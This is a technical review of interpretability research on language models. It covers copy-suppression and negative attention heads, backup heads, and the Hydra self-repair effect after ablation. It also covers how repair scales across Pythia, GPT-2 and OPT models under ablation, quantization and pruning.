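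*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traces the query of 11.10 to another source, the S-inhibition head 8.6. It splits the model's weight matrices into smaller parts and finds that parts of 8.6 contribute most to the parts of the query that direct 11.10 to a name. This is hard to reconcile with the replacement experiment, because if 8.6 could direct 11.10 by itself, 11.10 should still have attended more to one name after the replacement. Perhaps the two signals work only in combination, but neither study tests this.

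Anti-induction heads seem to be another case of copy suppression. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise its logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they promote "sat". Anti-induction heads attend to the same token but lower its logit. Copy suppression would produce this behavior automatically, because induction heads predict a token that is already in the text.

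McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several models on both behaviors, using repeated sequences of random tokens for anti-induction and the name task for copy suppression. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 Small on each. Random tokens have no grammar and no correct name, so a rule specific to names can't explain the result. But the correlation alone doesn't show that every such head uses the same mechanism as 10.7.

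Copy suppression also explains why these heads seemed to recall facts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word in GPT-2 Small by five, which raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. But the same change also made the model repeat true statements less often, which would not happen if the heads suppressed only false ones. When the prompt stated the truth, the model gave the true answer less than 90 percent of the time with attention multiplied by five, and less than 70 percent with attention multiplied by ten.

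With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer in 71 percent of the cases where that answer was part of the subject's name, and in 23 percent of the others. So suppressing the false word mostly helps when the model can copy the true answer from somewhere else.

Copying alone probably doesn't activate every negative head. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the name task with a task where the model must state the color of an object in a list. The model copies the answer from the text in both tasks, but a negative head is active only in the name task. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge they can't predict exactly when, or how strongly, copy suppression will occur.

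### Other models

Nobody has studied a negative head in another model as closely as head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative on the name task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

Gupta and colleagues turned the two weight tests into a selection method. On a sample of 2,048 tokens, they measured for each head how often a token's logit was among the five that the head lowered most after attending to that token, and how often the token's key was among the five that best matched its unembedding direction. A head's score was the lower of the two proportions. One head in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and two in the 12-billion-parameter model scored at least 0.5. The two heads in the larger model take away only about 5 percent of the logit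 difference, while the two highest-scoring heads in the smaller model take away about 25 percent.

In the Pythia models, they also removed the name-copying heads' output from the input to the selected heads, but left it in place for the rest of the model. The selected heads then wrote less strongly against the correct name. This supports the attention step in models that don't share GPT-2's embeddings, although the experiment covers only the name task.

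In Pythia-6.9B, the role of some heads depends on the subject matter. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* examined one head that favored the copied falsehood when the answer was a location but the truth when it was a language. Its average contribution over all prompts was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.78 logits. Ranking heads by average attribution would therefore miss this one among both the most positive and the most negative heads.

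Opposition also occurs outside attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues asked Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers examined 81 later directions, nearly all chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood, and found that 52 oppose those neurons. Like negative heads, these 52 directions lower a signal from earlier components. But the task doesn't test whether they respond to a word copied from the text, so I wouldn't call them copy suppression.

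### Confidence and calibration

Most attention heads make a model's predictions more certain. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's output from GPT-2 Small's final logits and measured the change in entropy. Head 10.7 reduced certainty the most. Heads 11.10 and 8.10 also reduced it, although 8.10 was one of the four S-inhibition heads in the name task.

They then measured calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives predictions a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them are correct. Their measure of overconfidence is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads increased overconfidence, and head 10.7 reduced it more than any other.

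The paper also states that removing head 10.7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident. This contradicts the measured sign, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should leave the model more overconfident. The paper's statement may have the direction reversed.

Unlike entropy neurons, which shrink all logits together, a negative head lowers particular tokens, so its effect is plainly visible in the attributions.

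### Why negative heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces these heads, and stress that what a head does in the finished model may not be the reason it formed.

A head that limits very confident predictions could be useful because overconfidence can raise the loss much more than it lowers it. Raising the probability of a right answer from 99 to 99.9 percent lowers the loss by only 0.009, while a tenfold drop in the right token's probability when the answer is wrong raises it by 2.3. The calibration results fit this theory, but they would look the same if the head formed for another reason and lowered confidence as a side effect.

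Negative heads may form to correct naive copying by early heads. Once a word such as "Beijing" has appeared in a text, it is more likely to appear again, and early heads may learn to copy such words indiscriminately. This explanation fits the "All's fair in love and" example well. It also explains why head 10.7 doesn't suppress function words, since one "of" doesn't make another more likely.

**Tied embeddings.** When a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the current token's embedding raises that token's own logit, which favors predicting an immediate repeat. Negative heads could correct this. The strongest ones McDougall and colleagues found were in models with tied embeddings, so tying may make the heads stronger. It isn't necessary, though, because the Pythia models have negative heads without tied embeddings.

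The function words don't help us choose among these theories. They tend to have short unembedding vectors, so the model is probably less confident about them and less likely to repeat them immediately, which is what the other two theories require.

Training checkpoints give better evidence. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that copy suppression heads and name movers each appear after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. To find out which comes first, Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on the name task throughout training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 31.7 percent of prompts, well below chance, although its predictions of ordinary text were still improving. The model was copying the repeated name, "John". Replacing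 the output of the heads responsible for this copying with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80.

They then took the head that contributes most to suppressing "John" in the finished model and traced it back through training.

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Projection onto "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
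| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

At step 2,000, the copying was already doing harm and the suppression had hardly begun. Dahiya and Blondin also replaced just this head in the early model with its fully trained version, which raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85, 35 percent of the way to its final value. Similar replacements closed 68 percent of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41 percent in the one-billion-parameter model.

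This is the order that the naive copying theory predicts, and it occurs in models without tied embeddings. But the head that Dahiya and Blondin studied lowers the logit of the wrong name, whereas 10.7 lowers that of the right one in the same task. They chose the head by its effect on the task, not by the weight tests, so it may be a different kind of head. The order also doesn't prove that copying caused the suppression to develop. As they point out, testing this would require changing how copying develops during training and seeing whether the suppression changes too.

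Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern in four of their six fully trained Pythia models. The logit lens shows the preference for the right name rising above its final value in the middle layers and then falling. When they followed four models through training, the strength of suppression broadly tracked the size of this overshoot, as we would expect if the heads form to correct it. However, when they compared the right name with the average of the vocabulary's other tokens instead of the wrong name, the score, on average, rose all the way to the last layer, so there was no overshoot for the heads to correct.

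## What later layers do when a component is ablated

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while checking that they hadn't missed any name movers in GPT-2 Small. Ablating the three name movers they had already found lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent.

To find out why, they repeated their path patching experiment in the ablated model. Heads that had contributed slightly toward the right name before the ablation now contributed the most. The two negative heads pushed against it less, and head 10.7 even began to push toward it. Later studies of compensation use the same basic procedure of ablating a component and then remeasuring what every later component contributes.

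### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The researchers picked eight of the heads that gained influence and called them backup name movers. They used a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, taking heads whose direct effect after the ablation exceeded 2 percent and that didn't already belong to another group, which ruled out the S-inhibition heads. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to "John".

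The backup heads contribute to the right answer even when nothing is ablated. When Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment, the eight heads contributed 0.57 logits in the clean run and 1.68 after the ablation.

A rise in attribution doesn't prove that the backup heads preserved the answer, so Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads at their clean outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which means the backup heads are responsible for part of the recovery. But holding them fixed removed 1.11 logits of direct contribution (1.68 minus 0.57), and the logit difference fell by only about half that, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

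Backup heads also make it harder to tell whether an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's 3.56. But when they removed the same groups of heads from the circuit and the full model, the full model often did much better. The smaller circuit was therefore a poor guide to what the model would do after an ablation, even though it accounted well for the clean run.

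### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla

The behavior might have been specific to GPT-2 Small or to the task. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally. For each prompt, they applied resample ablation to one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token, taking the replacement outputs from 15 other prompts.

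They expected an ablation to do at least as much damage as the attribution suggested, because it removes the layer's direct contribution and may also break later layers that depend on the missing output. In most layers and on most prompts, it did less damage than that. Attribution and ablation damage were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, where few components remain downstream that could respond.

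The researchers projected every later layer's output onto the direction of the model's top token, both in the clean run and after the ablation. They defined the compensation as the sum of the differences between the two runs. In one example, when they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they admit that the comparison is loose, since the model doesn't end up stronger.

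By contrast, many MLP layers lowered the top token's logit in the clean run but lowered it less after the ablation, an effect called the release of erasure.

McGrath and colleagues then plotted compensation against the ablated layer's direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line for each layer. At layer 23, the line explained 92 percent of the variance, so compensation was very nearly proportional to the direct effect. The slope of each line is the share of the lost direct effect that later layers restored. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the slope was about 0.7, so if a layer contributed 2 logits directly, later layers restored about 1.4 of them. The slope stayed below one in every layer after the thirteenth.

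Attention accounted for more of the compensation after ablations in earlier layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that erased less. A recovery of 70 percent at layer 23 would therefore reflect reduced erasure, which could be a reason to distrust the attribution. The same recovery at an earlier layer would reflect backup, which could be a reason to distrust the ablation instead.

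We can't cleanly separate the cases with these data, though, because an attention layer's contribution can rise when some of its heads copy the answer more or when its negative heads suppress the answer less. The study measured only the layer's total and left individual heads for future work.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, replacing the head's output with the one it produced on an unrelated passage. They used general text, up to a million tokens per model, rather than a chosen task.

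Most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so the researchers averaged over the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On these tokens, every model compensated for the individual ablation of many of its later-layer heads. The compensation was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still made the model's predictions worse.

The averages hide wide variation between tokens. Two heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model seemed to be partly compensated on average, but on individual tokens the model sometimes recovered almost nothing and sometimes recovered more than it had lost, so that the correct token's logit rose after the ablation of a head that had supported it. Head 14 in layer 20 of the same model had a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect barely predicted how much the logit would change.

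Smaller ablations did not give cleaner results than removing a whole layer, although Rushing and Nanda had thought they would because removing a layer might be too drastic. No simple rule such as "later layers restore 70 percent" fits the data, and the researchers doubt that a single mechanism explains all the compensation. A rule fitted to factual prompts in one Chinchilla model is not a sound basis for correcting attributions elsewhere. Even the average changes with model size, since Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models restore less.

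Part of the compensation came from the final normalization. Much of the rest came from later components, including a small number of neurons.

### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for most of the last MLP layer's response to an ablation. For example, they ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in its last MLP layer. On more than 40 percent of the tokens they examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. In the two Pythia models and GPT-2 Small, the neurons that compensated most were typically erasing neurons.

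The erasing neurons change from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to correct attributions by finding those neurons once and subtracting what they remove. For one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the researchers took the tokens where the model compensated most and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the compensation at each one. No neuron was among the ten on more than 16 percent of those tokens. Different neurons probably erase different kinds of prediction, which would fit earlier findings of neurons that suppress groups of related words.

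The layer's response also includes many small changes alongside the few large ones. Roughly 60 percent of its neurons hardly changed, but the other 40 percent changed a little, some in the helpful direction and some in the harmful one. These small changes largely cancel. Because the harmful changes reduce the layer's total compensation, the most helpful neurons can add up to more than that total.

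### How negative heads and backup heads differ

Negative heads compensate because the ablation leaves them with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much this matters in the indirect object task. For each attention head after the name movers, they took its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x, and after it, y. A head's share of the compensation is then

(y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later heads)

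Suppose a negative head's contribution goes from −1.2 to −0.4 and a backup head's goes from 0.1 to 1.3. The changes are 0.8 and 1.2, so the negative head accounts for 40 percent of the compensation, even though its contribution still counts against the right answer. For heads 10.7 and 11.10 together, the formula gives the 39 percent mentioned earlier. The denominator is a net total for attention heads, so the percentage excludes MLP layers and the normalization.

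Reduced suppression alone can raise a negative head's contribution only to zero. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7's contribution became positive after the ablation, so the head was presumably lowering "John" more than "Mary" by then. If so, its change combines weaker suppression of the answer with some new support for it.

Backup heads reach the same result from the opposite side.

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
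|---|---|---|
| When name movers copy a name | Attend to it more | Attend to it less |
| When they attend to a name | Lower its logit | Raise its logit |
| After the name movers' ablation | Suppress the right name less | Copy the right name more |

McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to check the first row. For each of 141 names, they calculated how a name mover's output for that name would affect a later head's attention to all 141. The copied name tended to rank near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads. So the name movers' output seems to make backup heads attend less to a name that the model has already copied.

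Backup heads don't seem to detect the copied name as negative heads do, by reading the part of the stream that points along its unembedding direction. In one test, the researchers removed everything along the right name's unembedding direction from what the later heads' queries received from the name movers and from 10.7, keeping the normalization scale frozen. Most backup heads contributed about as much as before, so that direction can't be what suppresses them. In a related test, the researchers added growing amounts of name mover 9.9's output to the input of a later head's query. The negative heads attended more to the right name even when the added vector contained only the part along the unembedding direction. For backup heads, that part alone didn't produce the expected fall in attention.

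Something else in the name movers' output must suppress the backup heads, but nobody has identified it. Direct logit attribution can't measure it, so two heads with the same attribution could trigger very different amounts of backup when removed.

### Why models compensate

Compensation is a surprising result of training. A model never loses an attention head in normal use, so any capacity used to compensate for that loss would seem to be wasted.

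Wang and colleagues proposed that dropout causes this compensation. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model during training and so may favor spreading a task over several heads. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in DeepMind's seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which was trained without any form of dropout. The Pythia models in which McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression were also trained without it. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation. It could still strengthen the backup heads in GPT-2, but testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout.

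Dropout may even work against one form of compensation. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest that dropout is why adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Phi don't oppose each other.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, and that a model learns more steadily if it can do without that component for a while. They call these breakages natural dropout, but nobody has shown that they happen.

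#### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft prediction that each layer updates to improve it. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same task. The first one to do it also leaves a signal that the task is done, and later heads then do something else. If we ablate the first head, the signal is missing and the next capable head does the task. On this view, compensation is a side effect of how the model normally works.

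Some evidence favors this account. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names with no ablation at all. In the indirect object task, they also start copying if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which suggests that both groups respond to the same cue. In GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head that seems to respond to its own output. Its direct effect fell when they added three times its output to the residual stream it reads, and fell further with larger multiples.

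Other evidence doesn't fit iterative inference. Some heads write more when they receive their own output, but they should write less if that output signals that the task is done. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token. It is also unclear how several layers could share a task that depends on a chain of specialized heads, such as choosing a name, which depends on the S-inhibition heads. Iterative inference may describe the last step of such a chain, where a head copies a word to the output, better than the earlier steps.

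#### Side effects of the ablation

Ablation puts a model in a state that it was not trained to handle and that no text might ever produce. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to compensate for ablation. They became more cautious after tracing part of the compensation to the normalization, and they suspect that other cases will have equally uninteresting explanations.

This can't be the whole explanation. Layers cancel part of one another's output even in clean runs, so the erasure that stops under ablation was already happening beforehand. The backup heads' response also depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues looked for other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers did. The documented backup heads did not respond to these ablations, though they should have if the response were a general reaction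 to damage.

#### A response that is always present

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a later component always responds to an earlier one in a fixed proportion. In their view, an ablation changes only the size of the input to the later component, and nothing switches on in response.

They tested this with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. The neurons at the core of the model's verdict fire differently on the two. The researchers set these neurons to intermediate values and described each value as a dose, λ. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value for that statement, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. If the theory is right, a later component's contribution to the verdict should follow a straight line:

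contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of zero, and γ is its response to the core. When γ is negative, the component opposes the core, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 percent of the range over which a component's contribution varied. Of the 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for other models and text. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. Similarly, Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads contributed more with each additional name mover they removed.

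The straight lines are good evidence against a switch that flips at one fixed dose. They are weaker evidence about single prompts, because each point averages hundreds of statement pairs. Components that switch at different doses on different prompts could produce an average that looks straight.

The theory also still allows for backup heads, but describes them differently. Suppose a head has an "own" contribution of 0.5 and a γ of −0.5. It contributes 0 in the clean run and 0.5 once the signal is gone. We can call it a dormant backup, or a head whose positive and negative contributions normally cancel. Both descriptions predict the same measurements, including a direct logit attribution of zero in the clean run.

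The idea of a dose helps explain why ablation results are so noisy. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1.0 on a true statement and 0.8 on its false partner, so the halfway point is 0.9. On the true statement, the normal value is 0.1 above the halfway point. Zero is 0.9 below it, nine times as far in the opposite direction, so zero ablation is a dose of −9. On the false statement, the normal value is 0.1 below the halfway point, so the same ablation is a dose of +9. In both cases, zero ablation exaggerates "false" rather than removing the neuron's information. Mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average, but the dose can be far from zero on a particular pair. In resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the replacement.

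Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and read the answer from a single token. It is unknown whether the same lines would appear on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found so much scatter.

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) offers an explanation of why training produces such responses to ablation. It argues that hierarchical structure in the training text gives rise to both induction heads and the Hydra effect. Copy suppression can compensate for an ablation only if the context contains other, partly redundant evidence for the answer, which hierarchically structured text would supply.

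### Which number shows a component's importance

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is unimportant if the model recovers completely from its loss, or whether it is important but other components can compensate. They don't settle the question. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether credit belongs to the layer that acts in the clean run or to the parts that would have acted in its absence. They suggest that philosophical work on actual causation, which deals with the causes of particular events, may help.

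*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* describes finding the effect while trying to automate circuit discovery by repeated ablation. It concludes that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact model works. Such a ranking may even put the most important components too low, if those are the ones whose loss the model compensates for best.

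Both papers argue that ablation remains usable because compensation is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda add that circuit discovery only needs to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components are far more important than the rest. If a head has a direct effect of 3.0 and later layers restore 70 percent of it, ablating the head still has a total effect of 0.9, which is easily distinguished from that of a head whose full effect is 0.1.

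The reply works less well for components near the cutoff, especially if the model compensates for some of them much more than for others. It fails when compensation is nearly complete, which can happen on the narrow tasks that circuit researchers favor. In GPT-2 Small, a search that discards any group of heads whose removal lowers the logit difference by less than 10 percent could discard all three name movers. The backup heads would then be performing the task, so the search would keep them and return a circuit that gets the right answer by a mechanism the intact model hardly uses.

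## Accounting for the whole gap across model sizes

Backup heads, weaker suppression and the final normalization can all reduce the effect of an ablation. Most earlier studies measured them in different models and with different methods, so we can't add their results to explain one gap. Gupta and colleagues measured all three in the same runs of the name task and defined them so that they add up exactly to the gap. They then compared models of different sizes.

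### The identity

They sort a model's attention heads and MLP layers into three groups. T contains the retrieval heads they damage, where "retrieval heads" is their term for heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit. CS contains the copy-suppression heads, and O contains everything else, including any undamaged retrieval heads.

Let m be the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, and aᵢ the attribution of component i, always divided by the clean run's scale. In any run,

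m = Σ_T aᵢ + Σ_CS aᵢ + Σ_O aᵢ + q

where q is whatever the component attributions leave out. In the clean run, q contains only the embedding's contribution and the biases. After the damage, it also contains the effect of dividing by the new scale instead of the clean one. Write Δ for the value after the damage minus the clean value, and define

- D = −Σ_T Δaᵢ, the direct contribution that the damage removes
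- R = Σ_CS Δaᵢ, the released suppression
- B = Σ_O Δaᵢ, the backup response
- N = Δq, the normalization term
- H = −Δm, the output harm

Taking the change on both sides gives −H = −D + R + B + N, or

H = D − R − B − N

Zero ablation sets the damaged heads' outputs to zero, so D is the sum of their clean attributions. H is the total effect, and D − H is the compensation, also called repair.

The terms add up by definition, so their sum checks the arithmetic but doesn't explain why any term changed. B is a net figure, so it is zero if one head gains a logit and another loses one. The rule for choosing copy-suppression heads affects the split between R and B but not the total repair, because a suppressing head that the rule misses counts toward B instead of R.

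### Ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Gupta and colleagues ranked the retrieval heads by clean attribution and zeroed the top ten. The logit difference fell by 0.97 less than the attributions predicted.

| Source of the repair | Logits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released suppression | 0.32 | 33% |
| Backup response | 0.51 | 53% |
| Normalization | 0.14 | 14% |

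How much suppression a model can release depends on its standing suppression, the amount by which the copy-suppression heads reduce the logit difference in the clean run. In GPT-2 XL this is 0.41 logits, or about 9 percent of the clean logit difference. Removing ten retrieval heads releases more than three quarters of it, which leaves little for larger ablations to release. In ablations of twenty or more heads, the backup response is at least twice as large as the release.

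With the largest ablations, the attributions alone predicted a higher logit for the wrong name, but on average the model still gave the right name the higher logit. Normalization began to add slightly to the harm after about 140 heads were ablated.

### Equal damage in six Pythia models

Ten heads supply between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the Pythia model, so removing the same number of heads damages some models more than others. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the models at a removed contribution of 0.5 logits, interpolating between ablations of different sizes.

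The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, so it ended about 0.05 above its clean score. The 12-billion-parameter model lost about 0.38 logits. Released suppression made up for 73 percent of the removed contribution in the small model and a little over 10 percent in the large one. The small model also had more standing suppression to release. It had 1.1 logits (about 25 percent of the clean score), compared with 0.2 (5 percent) in the large one.

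The interpolation is coarse for the four larger models. The researchers ablated one head and then ten, with no runs in between, and ablating ten removes far more than 0.5 logits. The estimates for these models therefore come from a straight line between those two points.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used one set of prompts to find ablations that removed about 0.86 logits. Where removing whole heads would miss this target, they scaled down the last head's output. They then applied the same ablations to 2,000 new prompts. The table gives the results in logits, with the backup response split between attention heads and MLP layers.

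| Parameters | Removed (D) | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

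The three smallest models recover slightly more than they lost. The other three recover 46, 32 and 32 percent of what they lost. This looks more like a sudden drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a gradual decline.

The step comes from the other attention heads, whose response falls from 0.75 logits at 1.4 billion parameters to 0.09 at 2.8 billion. Suppression can't explain it, since more suppression is released in the larger model. If we compared only the smallest and largest models, we would attribute most of the difference to suppression and miss the drop in the other heads' response.

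Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models have less suppression to release because their middle layers don't overshoot, which leaves less excess to correct. But the 2.8-billion-parameter model also overshoots, and it still recovers less than half of the loss. Even if the hypothesis is right about suppression, it doesn't explain why the other heads respond so much less. Part of the apparent fall after the peak also comes from the logit lens recomputing the scale at each layer rather than from suppression.

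### What a small net response can hide

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the larger models have almost no backup heads, as the table might suggest, by repeating the ablations while preventing selected heads from responding. For each model, they chose the smallest set of heads that supplied 90 percent of the positive attention response on the first set of prompts. They held these heads at their clean outputs at the last token and let everything after them recompute. In another condition, they also held the copy-suppression heads.

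| Parameters | Backup heads held | Net response of other heads | Harm, nothing held | Harm, backup held | Harm, both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 1 | 1.11 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

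The larger models have backup heads that reduce the harm to the answer. Holding these heads fixed added 0.30 logits of harm at 12 billion parameters (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.37), about four times the net attention response, and 0.84 logits at 2.8 billion, about nine times the net response. Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small and found 0.57 logits of harm.

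One possible explanation is cancellation. The net response adds up all the remaining heads, so 34 heads that help could be offset by others that do worse after the ablation. Another is that later components depend on what the backup heads write, so holding those heads fixed does further damage downstream. The experiment doesn't separate the two, and Gupta and colleagues leave cancellation for future work.

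In the three largest models, holding both groups fixed raised the harm above the removed contribution. At 2.8 billion parameters, the harm was twice as large as the attributions predicted. The components that were still free to respond must therefore have made the prediction worse on balance.

The one-billion-parameter model shows the opposite problem. A single head supplies nearly all of its backup response, roughly a logit, but preventing that response added only 0.10 logits of harm. Holding the suppressing heads fixed as well added another 0.94. The backup head probably normally restores enough support for the right name to keep the suppressing heads active. When it can't respond, they suppress less and make up most of the difference. If so, the release in the first table is near zero because the backup head compensated first, not because this model had no suppression to release.

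When the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' input, the backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly. The backup heads responded only when the retrieval heads' output was missing from the whole network, so they are probably reacting to changes in other components.

### Quantization and pruning

Ablation deletes a head's output, but companies that compress a model usually want to keep its heads working. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the accounting with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. They rounded the weights of selected retrieval heads to 15 levels, the symmetric form of 4-bit storage, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The quantized heads still produce output, so D is the measured drop in their attributions rather than their full attributions.

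For each model, the researchers quantized the number of heads that brought D closest to 0.5 logits. H/D, the share of the removed contribution that reached the output, rose from 0.55 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.91 in the 12-billion-parameter one, with some variation in between. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. Two mid-sized Pythia models are less comparable because their D never reached 0.5 logits. For these, the researchers used the largest D they could get, which took 40 heads at 1.4 billion parameters and 170 at 2.8 billion.

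The pruning results are less regular. The researchers zeroed half of all attention heads, sparing the copy-suppression heads. They searched up to 200,000 random selections for three "unlucky" ones that removed as many of the ten main retrieval heads as possible. With these selections, repair was positive but shrank as model size increased. With ordinary random selections, repair was around zero, with no trend across model sizes. Pruning this many heads removes many potential backup heads along with the retrieval heads, so we wouldn't expect it to match the ablation results closely.

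According to the paper's title, compression hurts more as language models scale, but benchmark scores often show the reverse. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that going from 8-bit to 4-bit storage lowered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score only from 73.08 to 72.67 percent. Under 4-bit storage, the score of a model with half a billion parameters fell from 21.31 to 12.77 percent.

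These findings are compatible because the harm depends on both how much compression removes and how much the model repairs. Suppose quantization removes 0.5 logits from a small model and 55 percent of that loss reaches the output, while it removes 0.1 logits from a large model and 91 percent reaches the output. The small model's output then loses about 0.28 logits and the large model's about 0.09. Gupta and colleagues match the damage across models to isolate the repair, so they don't test whether compression damages larger models less.

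Besides model size, the learning rate and other training settings affect quantization error. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found this in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* by following models of up to 32 billion parameters through training. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, which rules out differences in the data but not in those settings.

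### Carrying a ratio from one model to another

The Pythia results show that correcting attributions in a large model with the ratio of total effect to attribution measured in a small one could be very inaccurate. The table gives the share of the removed contribution that reached the output.

| Intervention | 410M | 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation removing 0.5 logits | −10% | 76% |
| Ablation removing about 0.8 logits | −8% | 68% |
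| Ablation of the top ten heads | about 20% | about 71% |
| 4-bit quantization | 55% | 91% |

In the first row, the large model loses three quarters of the removed contribution, whereas someone who had tested only the small model would expect it to lose nothing. The ratio also varies within one model. At 410 million parameters, switching from ablation to quantization at about the same D changes the ratio by 65 percentage points, more than the difference between the two models under quantization.

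Other small models give different ratios. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and removed the neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's value vector) that contributed most to each prediction. Removing the top 4, 16 and 64 of these lowered the predicted token's logit by 42, 50 and 47 percent of their summed attributions, respectively. These figures use raw logits, so they include any rescaling of the token's whole logit. Oskin reports that the same calculation gave a negative ratio in the original GPT-2, and recommends measuring the predicted token's margin over its strongest competitor instead.

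The trend toward less repair may not continue in larger models or hold on other tasks. Gupta and colleagues studied one task, with prompts built from 30 templates, and their main series uses a model family from 2023 and ends at 12 billion parameters. Each size has only one training run, and the error bars cover only variation between prompts, so the step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters could be particular to those runs.

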